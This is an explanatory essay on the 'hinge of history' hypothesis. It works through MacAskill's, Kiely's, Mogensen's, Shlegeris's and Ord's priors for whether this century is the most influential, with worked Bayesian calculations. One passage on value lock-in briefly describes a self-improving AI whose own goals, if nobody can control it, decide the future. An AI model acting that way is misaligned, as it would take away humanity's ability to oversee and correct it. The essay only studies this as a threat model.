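# How likely is it that this is the most influential century? Numerical estimates and forecasts of transformative AI

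## The claim being estimated and the parts of the calculation

The hinge of history hypothesis, or hinge claim for short, is the view that the present is the most influential time there has been or ever will be. Philosophers and forecasters argue about it mainly because of longtermism, the view that an action's effects on the far future matter most in judging it. For a longtermist donor, the answer affects whether to spend now or invest for later. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky have all endorsed the claim, according to *Hinge of history* (2022), an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. According to the entry, the claim is also arguably implicit in Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on artificial intelligence.

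Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". The hypothesis takes its name from a sentence in the second volume of his *On What Matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history." His reason was the pace of scientific and technological change over the last two hundred years. He thought that if people act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the universe's history, since "we could blow it, we could end it".

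Parfit asserts the claim more than he argues for it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), which became a chapter in a 2022 volume on Parfit's legacy, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill found no argument for the claim in Parfit's books and only a short one in the talk. Parfit argued there that a single disaster, such as a large asteroid, can wipe out a species that lives on one planet, and that the danger will fall once people live on several. MacAskill set out to make the claim precise enough to test, and concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true.

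### What influence means

Words like "important" and "critical" are too loose to carry a probability, so MacAskill fixes on one quantity. The influence of a time is the amount of expected good that one unit of resources can do if somebody spends it directly at that time instead of investing it. The idea comes from the economist Philip Trammell's model of when philanthropists should spend their money. In that model the expected good done at a time t depends on how much they spend, on how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and on a scale factor for the opportunities that the time offers. In symbols, more or less:

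expected good at t = s(t) × u(x)

Here x is the sum spent, u is a curve that rises ever more slowly as x grows, and s(t) is the influence of time t. The hinge claim is that s(t) is higher now than at any other t. An earlier forum post, MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, made the same comparison by calling one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct use only, to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second. He suggested a megajoule of usable energy as the unit, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

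A century can be full of great events and still have little influence in this sense. Influence requires knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of finding that out, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time rather than an influential one. Population also matters. The twentieth century may have been more important than the seventeenth, but the seventeenth had about a fifth as many people, so a single altruist could perhaps have done more then. There must also be opportunities to act. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened people in 1600 much as they do today, but nobody then knew of the danger or could have done anything about it. Because influence depends on what someone can do rather than on what happens, somebody in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, had enormous influence even if they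 never tried.

The definition is less clear than it looks, as MacAskill's colleague Andreas Mogensen pointed out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). One puzzle is whose probabilities to use in calculating "expected good". MacAskill uses ours. But if we use our own knowledge to judge what people in 1600 could have done, their ignorance should not count against them, and MacAskill plainly wants it to. Mogensen offers a repair that seems to work, which he credits to two readers. We imagine that a person in 1600 tries to do the most good and chooses by their own beliefs, and we then score that choice by ours.

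MacAskill has no similar fix for the unclear line between spending and investing. He counts time spent persuading people of impartial altruism as investment, but he lists shaping a period's values, for instance through religious institutions, as a possible exception to the poor direct opportunities of 1600. Longtermists also can't define investment as whatever pays off in the distant future, because everything they want to do would then count as investment. This doesn't matter for a prior that treats all centuries alike, but it matters a good deal when someone argues from evidence that the present outranks 1600 or 2300, because the ranking may depend on whether, say, founding a new field of research counts as spending or investing.

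### Which claim gets the number

Estimates of the probability of "the hinge claim" do not all concern the same claim. The 2019 post is about whether this is the most influential century ever, past centuries included. Ord's well-known comment on the post is about the slightly different question of how likely a one-off event such as lock-in or extinction is to happen for the first time this century. (Lock-in, in the broad sense, is any event after which hardly anyone can change the general course of the future, and extinction is the extreme case.) Ord thinks that if such an event happens in a century, that century has a decent chance of being the most influential one. This is plausible, but it is a further step, and MacAskill objected that he and Ord were setting priors on different propositions.

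Also in the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how likely it is that this century is the most influential from now on. This leaves out past centuries, to which nobody can send resources. Mogensen likewise thinks the comparison that matters for decisions is with people who exist now or will exist later. Another commenter, Greg Lewis, suggested leaving out the far future as well, because nobody can count on passing money down for more than about a thousand years. MacAskill took this up as a "restricted" version of the claim, limited to the next 1,000 years. He grants that it is much more plausible at the outset than the full claim, but doesn't estimate its probability.

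If this century is the most influential ever, it is also the most influential from now on, and therefore the most influential of the next ten, counting itself. So the probability cannot fall as the comparison narrows. Suppose humanity lasts 10,000 centuries in all, 2,000 of them already past, and every century has the same chance. The present century is then the most influential ever with probability 1 in 10,000, the most influential from now on with probability 1 in 8,000, and the most influential of the next ten with probability 1 in 10. Most of the increase comes from leaving out the far future, which raises the probability 800-fold, compared with 1.25-fold for leaving out the past.

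The version of the claim in MacAskill's chapter does not fit into the chain. The claim there is that we are among the most influential people ever, for example among the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. MacAskill moved from centuries to people because people living at the same time have different opportunities. For example, a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot use opportunities open only to a well-funded foundation. The more important change is that the claim now includes a vast future population. If humanity dies out in 2090, the chapter's claim is false, however much people alive today could have done to prevent it.

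Mogensen thinks that this changes the subject. Parfit's hinge is a period in which survival is in doubt, which makes it urgent to lower the risk of extinction. But anyone who *knew* the chapter's claim to be true would know that humanity survives, and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. The objection looks right as a reading of Parfit, and MacAskill partly concedes it in advance. He says that his version may be far from anything Parfit would endorse, and that Parfit would accept that if civilization gets through the next few centuries, then we are among the most influential people ever. To get the probability of the chapter's claim, one multiplies the probability of this conditional by the probability of getting through. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that Parfit thought self-destruction extremely likely, and infers that Parfit would have put the full claim above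 10%. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, which raises the prior by many orders of magnitude.

### Two ways the present could qualify

One way this century could be the most influential is if humanity is passing through a temporary period of unusually high extinction risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this "the time of perils", and Ord defended the idea at length in *The Precipice* (2020). On this view, the danger began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens will soon add to it. It will end within a few centuries, when people have become wise enough to handle their technology or have settled other planets.

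High risk alone would not make this the most influential century. Later centuries may matter more if they are more dangerous, and a risk that nobody can reduce gives people no extra influence. The danger also has to end. If the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity can expect to complete nine more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to ten. If the 10% risk applies only to this century, with a million safe centuries to follow, removing it takes the same work but adds about 100,000 expected centuries.

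The other way involves AI. On what MacAskill calls the value lock-in view, people invent a technology that lets those alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. He associates this view above all with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In their scenario, a machine that can improve its own intelligence uses each gain to make the next one, and within days or weeks it may be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. What happens to the reachable universe then depends on the goals of whoever controls the machine, or on the machine's own goals if nobody can control it.

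The second route, lock-in, supports a stronger claim than the first, a time of perils. A time of perils might last for several centuries, as Parfit seems to have assumed, and this century need not be the worst of them. On the lock-in view, almost everything important is decided within a few decades, though people could still use the decades before then to prevent an earlier extinction or to shape the values of those who will be alive when lock-in happens. A forecast about AI bears on both routes, because in Ord's estimates misaligned AI accounts for more of this century's existential risk (the risk of extinction or equally permanent ruin) than everything else combined.

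### Priors, odds and Bayes factors

All of these arguments use the same piece of probability theory, which an everyday example can show. Suppose a household gets a parcel on one day in ten. Before anyone has looked or listened, the probability that a parcel has come today, called the prior, is 10%. The prior can also be written as odds of 1 to 9, which compare the chance that a parcel has come with the chance that it has not.

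Then the dog barks. The dog barks on 90% of the days with a parcel, but also on 30% of the days without one. Dividing the one figure by the other gives 3, the Bayes factor, and this multiplies the odds: 1 to 9 becomes 3 to 9, which is the same as 1 to 3. So the posterior, the probability after hearing the dog, is 25%. Counting days gives the same result. In a hundred days the dog barks on 9 of the 10 parcel days and on 27 of the other 90, and 9 out of 36 is a quarter. In general:

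posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Bayes factor = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

The dog is right about parcels nine times out of ten, in a manner of speaking, and the parcel is still more likely not to be there. That is what a low prior does, and the priors in the dispute about the hinge claim are very much lower than one in ten. (When they are that low, odds and probabilities are practically the same number.)

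Footnote 26 of MacAskill's chapter wrongly defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds, which are 1/3 in the parcel case, where the Bayes factor is 3. The error does not affect the argument. The main text gives 10 million as the factor needed to raise the claim's probability from one in a hundred million to 10%, which is correct, allowing for rounding, for a Bayes factor, while the posterior odds would be 1/9.

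### The three inputs

Any estimate based on AI depends mainly on three numbers. The first is the prior, for which published proposals differ very widely. The second is the AI forecast, the probability that transformative AI arrives by some date, usually 2050. "Transformative" here means changing the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, though not all forecasters use this word or apply the same test. The third is the lock-in probability, the chance of lock-in this century given that transformative AI arrives this century.

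Suppose the chance of transformative AI this century is 60%, and the chance of lock-in given such AI is 30%. The chance of both is then 18%. The hinge claim also requires that people alive now can affect the outcome and that no other century offers more influence. If the chance that both of these hold, given AI and lock-in, is 50%, the AI route alone gives the hinge claim a probability of 9%. The prior provides a check on this figure. Moving from a prior of one in a million to 9% requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 100,000, while moving from one in twenty requires a factor of less than 2.

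## Uniform priors over centuries and people

The prior of one in a million comes from MacAskill's 2019 post. He took a trillion years as an early estimate for the end of time, because the last stars will have formed by about then, and he gave civilization a 0.01% chance of surviving that long. A trillion years is 10 billion centuries, so:

expected centuries = 10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000,000

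If each of a million centuries has the same chance of being the most influential, this century's chance is 1 in 1,000,000. MacAskill thought this was too low in one respect, because each century has fewer people after it than the one before, so the last century can hardly be as good a candidate as the first. Spreading the chance evenly over only the first tenth of the million centuries gives 1 in 100,000, the figure he then used. He called the argument very rough and said he didn't know the right prior.

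The estimate of a million centuries comes from a 0.01% chance of 10 billion centuries. It leaves out the centuries in every shorter history, which is why MacAskill called it a lower bound. No possible history in the calculation lasts a million centuries, and the figure of 1 in a million fits neither a civilization that lasts a trillion years nor one that ends in 2100. In the first case, a uniform prior gives this century 1 chance in 10 billion. In the second, no later century can compete with this one.

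### From centuries to people

In his later chapter, MacAskill replaced centuries with people, and the rough argument with a general rule, Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. He uses the philosopher Teruji Thomas's wording: "a rational agent's priors locate him uniformly at random within each possible world". If a world contains n people, ranked by any property, the chance that you are among the top m is m/n before you know anything else about yourself. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million inhabitants, so the prior chance that a given one of them is among its 100 funniest people is 1 in 54,000.

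It remains to count the people. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With only a billion people per century, far fewer than now, that makes 10,000 trillion people (10^16). The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. If people settle 0.1% of them, and each settlement has as many people as the Earth, the total is a trillion trillion (10^24). The chance of being among the million most influential is then:

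m/n = 10^6 ÷ 10^24 = 10^-18, or 1 in a million trillion

MacAskill compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people (10^14), the chance is 10^6 ÷ 10^14, or 1 in 100 million.

The smaller of these priors is a trillion times lower than the 2019 prior of 1 in a million. A factor of 10,000 comes from the change of claim, since the top million people are one ten-thousandth of a century's population if that population is ten billion. The remaining factor of 100 million comes from assuming a larger future, because 10^24 people would fill 10^14 such centuries instead of a million. MacAskill says that the precise numbers don't matter for his argument, as long as they are astronomical. But his two examples differ by a factor of ten billion, so overcoming the smaller prior takes evidence ten billion times as strong.

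A uniform prior over people also depends on who could have been "you". Shulman pointed out in a later discussion that bacteria have outnumbered humans on Earth by more than 10^24 to one. If you might have been a bacterium, being human is already a greater coincidence than any in MacAskill's chapter. Shulman concluded that such coincidences cancel out once people take account of their own situation. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, was less troubled by a similar worry of Bostrom's. He argued that all reasoning from frequencies has to start by choosing a class to count, so the problem is not unique to self-sampling.

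The m/n rule applies within a world of a given size and does not give the probability of that size. In March 2020 MacAskill restated his original prior in the same form, saying that if civilization lasts for n centuries, the chance that this one is the most influential is 1/n.

### Averaging over possible lifespans

Nobody knows n, so a single prior requires some kind of average. In 2019 MacAskill averaged the lifespans and then took one over the result. William Kiely, a commenter on the post, argued that he should have done it the other way round: work out 1/n for each possible lifespan, and then average those. Kiely counted only this century and later ones, which gives:

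prior = P(1 century left) × 1 + P(2 centuries left) × 1/2 + P(3 centuries left) × 1/3 + …

If civilization ends this century, then this century is the most influential of those left, because it is the only one. The prior therefore cannot be lower than the probability of extinction this century, which Kiely thought was well above 1 in 100,000. He also argued that the probabilities for all centuries must add up to 100%, because exactly one century is the most influential. If each of the 10 billion possible centuries gets 1 in a million, the total is 1,000,000%.

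Kiely worked out two examples. In one, the risk of extinction is 1% in every century. The chance that civilization has exactly k centuries left is then 0.99^(k−1) × 0.01, and the prior is:

1% × 1 + 0.99% × 1/2 + 0.98% × 1/3 + 0.97% × 1/4 + … = 4.65%

The series has an exact sum, so a reader can check this without a spreadsheet. For a constant risk r it is r/(1−r) × ln(1/r), and with r = 0.01 that is 0.0101 × 4.605 = 0.0465. (Kiely stopped at 1,000 centuries, which makes no visible difference, because the chance of getting that far is about 0.004%.)

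In the other example there is a 10% risk of extinction this century, then no risk at all until the thousandth century, when civilization certainly ends. Only two lifespans are possible:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 0.1009, or 10.09%

A prior of one over the average lifespan in centuries would be 0.11% here. MacAskill's restriction to the first tenth of centuries would raise it to 1.11%, still far below the 10% chance that this century is the last.

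The table compares the two examples. The last two rows are illustrations and not Kiely's own figures.

| | 1% risk in every century | 10% risk this century, then safety until the thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of centuries left | 100 | 900 |
| One over the average | 1% | 0.11% |
| Average of 1/n (Kiely) | 4.65% | 10.09% |
| Part of Kiely's figure due to futures of more than ten centuries | 1.79% | 0.09% |
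| Average of 1/n if 2,000 past centuries also count | 0.048% | 0.035% |

Kiely's priors are high mainly because civilization might end soon. A future of one century adds a thousand times as much to the average as an equally probable future of a thousand centuries. In the second example, the chance of extinction this century accounts for 10 of the 10.09 percentage points. In the first example, where this century is not especially dangerous, civilization has less than a 10% chance of ending within ten centuries, but those cases still account for more than 60% of the prior.

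These priors are also high because Kiely left out the past. If 2,000 centuries of humanity came before this one, it is one of at least 2,001 even if civilization ends in 2100, and both priors fall below 0.05%. Leaving out the past hardly matters when a long future is certain, but when a short one is a real possibility, it raises the prior about a hundredfold in one example and nearly three hundredfold in the other. So a prior of 5% or 10% applies only to the claim that this century is the most influential *from now on*, not to the claim that it is the most influential ever.

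Vasco Grilo, another writer on the forum, averaged over a distribution meant to express ignorance. He considered this century's share of all the "effective computation" there will ever be, by which he means processing, in brains or in machines, that makes a difference to welfare. The expected share is his prior. The future could hold at least 10^54 lives, and this century has fewer than 10^10, so the share might be as small as 10^-44. Grilo assumed that it is as likely to lie between a tenth and one as between a hundredth and a tenth, and so on down through all 44 powers of ten. For a distribution of this kind, with smallest value a and largest value 1:

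expected share = (1 − a) ÷ ln(1/a) = 1 ÷ ln(10^44) = 1 ÷ 101.3 = 0.987%

He concluded that the prior is just under 1%. If he had instead used one over the expected number of lives, he would have got 10^-18, even with a conservative estimate of 10^28 lives to come.

The prior depends on the size of the future only through its logarithm, so even huge changes in that size have modest effects. Lowering the largest possible ratio from 10^44 to 10^14, roughly the ratio implied by MacAskill's trillion trillion people, raises the prior only to 3.1%. Grilo's result depends much more on the other end of the range. Nine tenths of it comes from the 1-in-44 chance that this century holds between a tenth and all of the effective computation there will ever be. That chance follows from the shape of the distribution, not from any estimate of extinction risk.

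Much of that top range also looks impossible. About 100 billion people have already lived, so if shares are measured in lives, ten billion people this century can make up at most about a tenth of the total. If a tenth is the largest possible share, the same formula gives 0.1%. Grilo's 1% would require this century's machines to do far more effective computation than all the brains of the past.

### Whether short futures should count

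MacAskill accepted Kiely's correction and replied that he should have used the harmonic mean of the possible populations, which is the reciprocal of the average of 1/n, where n is the population. In Kiely's second example, the ordinary mean is 900 centuries and the harmonic mean is 9.9. He also noted that, with this correction, the chance of being the most influential person ever is close to the chance of being the most influential person in a world with few people.

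But he did not think this helped the hinge claim, because being the most influential person in a small world matters much less. He argued that a longtermist can simply assume a large future and take a uniform prior within it. His 2020 restatement has the same effect, because it puts the prior on the joint claim that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. In Kiely's second example, if a thousand centuries count as enormous, that prior is 0.9 × 1/1,000, or 0.09%, which excludes the other ten percentage points.

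Kiely answered that worlds with small populations can matter a great deal when people decide what to do. Humanity may soon face a great challenge, such as handing over the future to a benevolent AI. Life would flourish for billions of years if people succeeded, but otherwise they would soon die out. If they saved their money for later generations and failed, their world would have a small population, even though they could have given it a large one.

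Kiely seems right about this. A longtermist donor hopes to change the size of the future, among other things, and so cannot assume a large future before deciding whether to work for one. A donor who ignores the worlds in which humanity dies out also ignores the extinctions that their money might have prevented.

Some extinctions would happen whatever anyone did, so the full 10.09% is not necessarily the number to act on. Another commenter replied to Kiely that a short future people can do little about adds a lot to the probability that this century ranks first, but very little to the expected good anyone can do. If, for example, people could have prevented the extinction in 30% of the histories that end this century, the part of the prior relevant to action would be about 3%, well below Kiely's figure but more than thirty times MacAskill's.

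An averaged prior already includes an estimate of this century's extinction risk. Anyone who starts from 10.09% and then raises it because nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens make this century dangerous is counting the danger twice. The conditional rule of 1/n avoids this because it separates the chance of a long future from the chance that this century is special within it.

### The extinction risk implied by the 2019 prior

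Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, attacked the 2019 calculation from another side. If civilization has a 0.01% chance of lasting 10 billion centuries, and this century is a typical one, how high is the risk of extinction per century? Call it r. Then:

(1 − r)^10,000,000,000 = 0.0001

r ≈ ln(10,000) ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 9.2 × 10^-10, or about 0.00000009%

That is less than one in a billion. MacAskill had said elsewhere that he put the existential risk of the next century below 1%, which is technically consistent with that figure. Shlegeris guessed that MacAskill's real estimate was closer to 0.1%, about a million times higher than one in a billion.

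Shlegeris credits Lewis with a version of the argument that allows the risk to vary between centuries. Even if all the danger falls in a few centuries and the rest are perfectly safe, a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years requires that no more than one century in a million have a risk above 0.09%. (Shlegeris gives 0.07%, apparently a slip.) So anyone who accepts that chance and puts the risk this century at 0.1% already believes that this century is about one in a million for danger. It is hard to see why the evidence would be strong enough to establish that but too weak to establish anything more.

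Shlegeris would rather reason from present dangers to the length of the future than the reverse, because people have better evidence about those dangers than about whether humanity will last a trillion years. If nuclear weapons alone carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, and later centuries are similar, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand centuries and a less than 1% chance of surviving five thousand. On these assumptions, believing that this century is ordinary means expecting a short future, and gives no reason to think the present is safe.

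The revised argument avoids the objection because it includes no probability that humanity will last any particular length of time. It begins with "if there are n people", which implies nothing about the risk of extinction this century. MacAskill noted that people now might have little influence whether that risk is high or low. Shlegeris agreed that the restatement solved the problem, but he kept a separate objection about how early in history we seem to live.

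The escape has a price, which MacAskill acknowledged. With his prior, at least one of the following is almost certainly true before any evidence comes in:

- the risk of extinction is practically zero;
- humanity will not have a long future;
- the risk is higher now than it will be later, but harder to prevent;
- people in the future will have other ways of affecting just as much value;
- most of what matters does not lie in the future after all.

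The list leaves out the usual longtermist story of a time of perils that people alive now can help to end safely. As Shlegeris remarked, that story starts with a probability of practically zero. MacAskill does think that evidence should then move people far from this starting point.

### Mogensen's criticism

In Mogensen's preferred version of the hinge claim, only the *expected* number of future people has to be astronomical. It is tempting to think that the prior must still be tiny, namely one over that expected number. But self-sampling does not imply this, as Mogensen shows with the same reasoning as Kiely, whom he credits. Let N be the number of people still to come, counting those alive now, in millions. Given that N equals n, the chance of being among the top million is 1/n. The law of total probability then gives:

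prior = sum over all n of (1/n) × P(N = n)

This is the average of 1/N, which can be vastly larger than one over the average of N. Mogensen's example is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In millions, that is N = 7,700, and this possibility alone contributes:

0.1 × 1/7,700 = 0.000013, or 1 in 77,000

MacAskill's figure was 1 in a million trillion, so the prior has risen by thirteen orders of magnitude.

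The mathematics is right, so a vast expected future does not imply a vanishingly small prior. But a prior of 1 in 77,000 is still low. Even if the present generation were certain to be the last, the prior would only be 1 in 7,700, because a million people are a small part of 7.7 billion. This remaining improbability comes from comparing people alive today with one another, not from the time we live in, and someone who knows that they are rich, educated and concerned about the far future can discount much of it. The claim about centuries involves no such comparison, so the same 10% chance of extinction gives it a prior of at least 10%.

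The result also depends almost entirely on the assumed chance of extinction. Lowering that chance from 10% to 1% reduces the prior to 1 in 770,000, and lowering it to 0.1% reduces the prior to 1 in 7.7 million. Mogensen has therefore shown that a believer in the hinge claim need not start from a prior of 10^-18, but the higher prior mostly reflects how likely humanity is to die out soon. MacAskill's reply to Kiely also applies here, as does Kiely's answer to it. Neither average includes the chance that people now could prevent the extinction.

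Mogensen also considers whether MacAskill could get a low prior by comparing us with past people instead of future people. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that only the comparison with present and future people matters for decisions. This settles the practical question but not whether we are the most influential people *ever*, which is the subject of MacAskill's chapter.

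His other reply is more awkward for MacAskill, who believes people now have more influence than people at any earlier time. Self-sampling gives that belief a low prior too, but MacAskill evidently thinks the evidence is strong enough to overcome it. A prior of about 1 in 100,000 is therefore not enough by itself to reject a claim of this kind.

In his 2019 paper, Mogensen used self-sampling to ask what our being unusually important would imply about how long humanity will last. Suppose that there will be either 100 billion people in total or 100 trillion, and that the 10 billion who live through the time of perils are more important than everybody else. They make up the top 10% of the smaller population and the top 0.01% of the larger one, so you are 1,000 times more likely to find yourself among them if humanity dies out early. Someone who started with a 5% credence in early extinction,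 or odds of 1 to 19, should move to odds of 1,000 to 19, or about 98%.

Kiely's second example works the same way. If this century is the most influential of those left, the probability that civilization ends in it is 10 ÷ 10.09, or 99%. Under a uniform prior, anyone who believes the hinge claim has a strong reason to doubt that humanity has a long future. Mogensen sees one way to avoid this gloomy conclusion, which is to decide that people today have much less power over the long run than they appear to. He leans towards this view but is not sure of it.

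His argument is related to the better-known Doomsday Argument, which infers early extinction merely from how early we were born. If the Doomsday Argument worked, it would raise the probability of the short futures in Kiely's average, and so raise the prior. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, argues that it fails. In his example, there is an even chance that humanity will total 100 billion people or 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. Self-sampling alone would multiply the odds of early extinction by a million. Thomas holds that once you know your place in history, your confidence in early extinction should match its known chance, which is still one half.

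Many philosophers reach the same result through the self-indication assumption, which makes worlds more probable in proportion to the number of people in them. This raises the probability of a long future before you learn when you live, and learning that cancels the increase. MacAskill accepts the assumption. Mogensen thinks it blocks the Doomsday Argument but not his own argument, because the same increase cannot offset both.

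The self-indication assumption also explains when one over the average lifespan is the right prior. Kiely's second example, with every century equally populous, gives a 10% probability to a future of one century and 90% to a future of a thousand. Weighting each probability by the number of centuries gives odds of 0.1 to 900. The average of 1/n is then 0.11%, exactly one over the average lifespan. This is the right prior for someone who accepts the assumption and doesn't know which century they live in. When they learn that it is the first, the probabilities return to 10% and 90%, and the prior to 10.09%.

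People know roughly when they live, so Kiely's average is the better choice for the claim about this century and later ones, provided that every century in a given history is equally likely to be the most influential. Ord rejects that condition because he thinks early centuries are more likely to be the most influential than late ones.

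## Priors that favour early times

Ord favours early centuries because some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or somebody fixes the world's values for good in the 23rd century, little or nothing will be left to decide in the 40th. A late century can contain the decisive event only if every earlier century has passed without one, so the prior should fall with time even if all centuries are equally dangerous.

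The reason for favouring early centuries is easiest to see when the risk is known and constant. Suppose lock-in or extinction has a 1% chance of happening in any century, provided neither has happened before. The chance that one first happens in century n is then 0.99^(n−1) × 1%, which is 1% for the first century, 0.37% for the hundredth and 0.00004% for the thousandth.

Shulman made the same point with a yearly risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a permanent outcome, either extinction or a civilization so stable that nobody can change its course. The chance that neither has happened after 1,000 years is 37%. After 10,000 years it is 0.0045%, and after a million years it is less than 10^-434. Anyone who thinks the future might still be undecided in a million years must therefore expect the yearly chance to average far below 1 in 1,000.

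Shulman added that later populations will probably be much larger, which reduces the influence of each unit of resources. If lock-in is about as likely when people settle other galaxies as when they settle the solar system, but billions of times as many people are alive by then, the later period can hardly be the most influential by this measure. The Stone Age doesn't rank first either, because a period also needs a real opportunity for lock-in and someone trying to use it. Shulman expects the chance of lock-in to rise as technology makes it possible, then fall because it may already have happened.

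MacAskill called these arguments powerful and said he should have included them in his post. He objected only to the suggestion that a distant, populous era was "not an option". If people can't steer the far future better than chance until they have computers the size of solar systems, he argued, then the most influential time comes after that, however many people there are. Shulman replied that he was talking about expected influence and had not meant to rule anything out.

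### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

Nobody knows the rate at which such events happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Suppose an event has the same unknown probability p in every period, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. For a given p, the chance of n periods without the event is (1−p)^n. After n quiet periods, each value of p therefore has a weight proportional to (1−p)^n, and the chance of the event in the next period is the average of p with these weights. With both integrals running from 0 to 1:

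∫ p(1−p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1−p)^n dp = 1/((n+1)(n+2)) ÷ 1/(n+1) = 1/(n+2)

This is Laplace's rule. It gives 1/2 before anyone has observed anything, 1/3 after one quiet period and 1/12 after ten.

Ord thinks that rates close to zero or one are more likely than rates in between, so he prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives p a starting weight proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)). After n quiet periods, the same averaging gives a chance of 1/(2n+2) that the event happens in the next period. This is again 1/2 at the start, but it falls to 1/4 after one quiet period and 1/22 after ten.

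When the rate is unknown, the chance that the event first happens in a given century falls more slowly than when the rate is fixed at 1%, because a long record without the event is evidence of a low rate. The chance still falls quickly. Under Laplace's rule, judged before the first period, the chance that the event first happens in period n is 1/(n(n+1)). That puts 91% of the probability in the first ten periods, 8% in the next ninety and 0.9% in the nine hundred after that.

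Ord's first comment describes this differently. He wrote that each order of magnitude of time has an equal unconditional chance of containing the event, so that centuries 1 to 10 are as likely as centuries 10 to 100. This is a slip, and it conflicts with his later statement that the chance falls as 1/n². The chance is the same for each order of magnitude only if it is conditional on the event not having happened yet. However many centuries have passed without the event, there is about a 90% chance that it happens before that number grows tenfold.

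### From 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained the event, the chance that this century contains it is 1 in 2,002 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,002 under the Jeffreys prior. Ord rounds these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, on the grounds that the extra 2 comes only from dividing time into centuries.

The rounding is harmless here, but with a short record the size of the pieces matters. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten trials of a year each and gets 10/21, or 48%. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. For a quiet record of length T, the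 chance of the event in the next stretch of length t is then:

t ÷ (T + t)

With T = 2,000 centuries and t = 1, this gives 1 in 2,001.

Ord then prefers to measure history in human lifetimes instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he treats the next century as about a twentieth of human history instead of a two-thousandth. This makes the chance of a pivotal event this century about 1 in 20 with Laplace's rule and 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior. Ord thinks the available evidence can easily raise this above 10%. Reaching 10% requires a Bayes factor of 2.1 from a prior of 5%, or 4.3 from a prior of 2.5%.

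Measuring time in lifetimes instead of centuries raises the prior more than assuming that it falls over time. MacAskill's uniform prior in 2019 was 1 in 100,000. Laplace's rule, applied to centuries, raises this 50-fold to 1 in 2,000, and counting lifetimes raises it another 100-fold to 1 in 20. Using the Jeffreys prior instead of Laplace's rule halves the probability. If time is measured in centuries, reaching 10% would take a Bayes factor of 222 from the Laplace prior of 1 in 2,000, or 444 from the Jeffreys prior of 1 in 4,000.

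Ord's share of a twentieth is a little low. Demographers commonly estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. A little over 8 billion are alive now, which is 7%, or 1 in 14. But this share only approximates the ratio Ord's clock depends on, which compares the number of lifetimes that will end in the next century with the number that have already ended. For example, if 10 billion lifetimes end in the next hundred years, on top of the 109 billion that have ended so far, the formula for continuous time gives 10 ÷ 119, or 8.4%.

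Ord would also accept measuring time in years of human life. One commenter calculated that this would give a chance between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7, because people now alive have lived about 15% of all the years humans have ever lived. That figure also counts only years already lived. If the 8 billion people alive today are about 30 years old on average, they have lived roughly 0.25 trillion years, and all humans together have lived about 1.6 trillion. A century with ten billion people alive would add another trillion, which makes the chance 1 ÷ (1.6 + 1), or 38%. With the same rule and the same uneventful history, counting centuries instead gives 0.05%.

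Counting people makes some sense, because a century with more people has more chances to produce the decisive event if that event is something somebody invents or does. But having more people also reduces what each unit of resources can achieve, and influence is defined per unit of resources. MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for setting the prior over people, but he used it to argue for a low prior. He would ask whether we are among the 100,000 most influential people ever. A uniform prior over just the first 100 billion people makes the chance of that 1 in a million. Setting the prior over people therefore makes it more likely that something decisive happens this century, without making it more likely that a given person can do much about it.

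### A pivotal event or a maximum

Ord estimates when an event first happens, while MacAskill estimates when influence peaks. Another commenter illustrated the difference by contrasting the first year in which anyone was called Steve with the year that had the most Steves. First occurrences tend to come early in any history, whereas a maximum may come at any time.

The distinction also affects what history can show about the two priors. One participant argued that, under a uniform prior, it would have been extremely unlikely for humanity to reach the Moon within its first million years, or for farming to lead to the modern world within 10,000 years. Someone replied that, under Ord's kind of prior, it would have been just as surprising that these things took so long. MacAskill thought the examples proved little unless somebody could show that such events matter more than those still to come.

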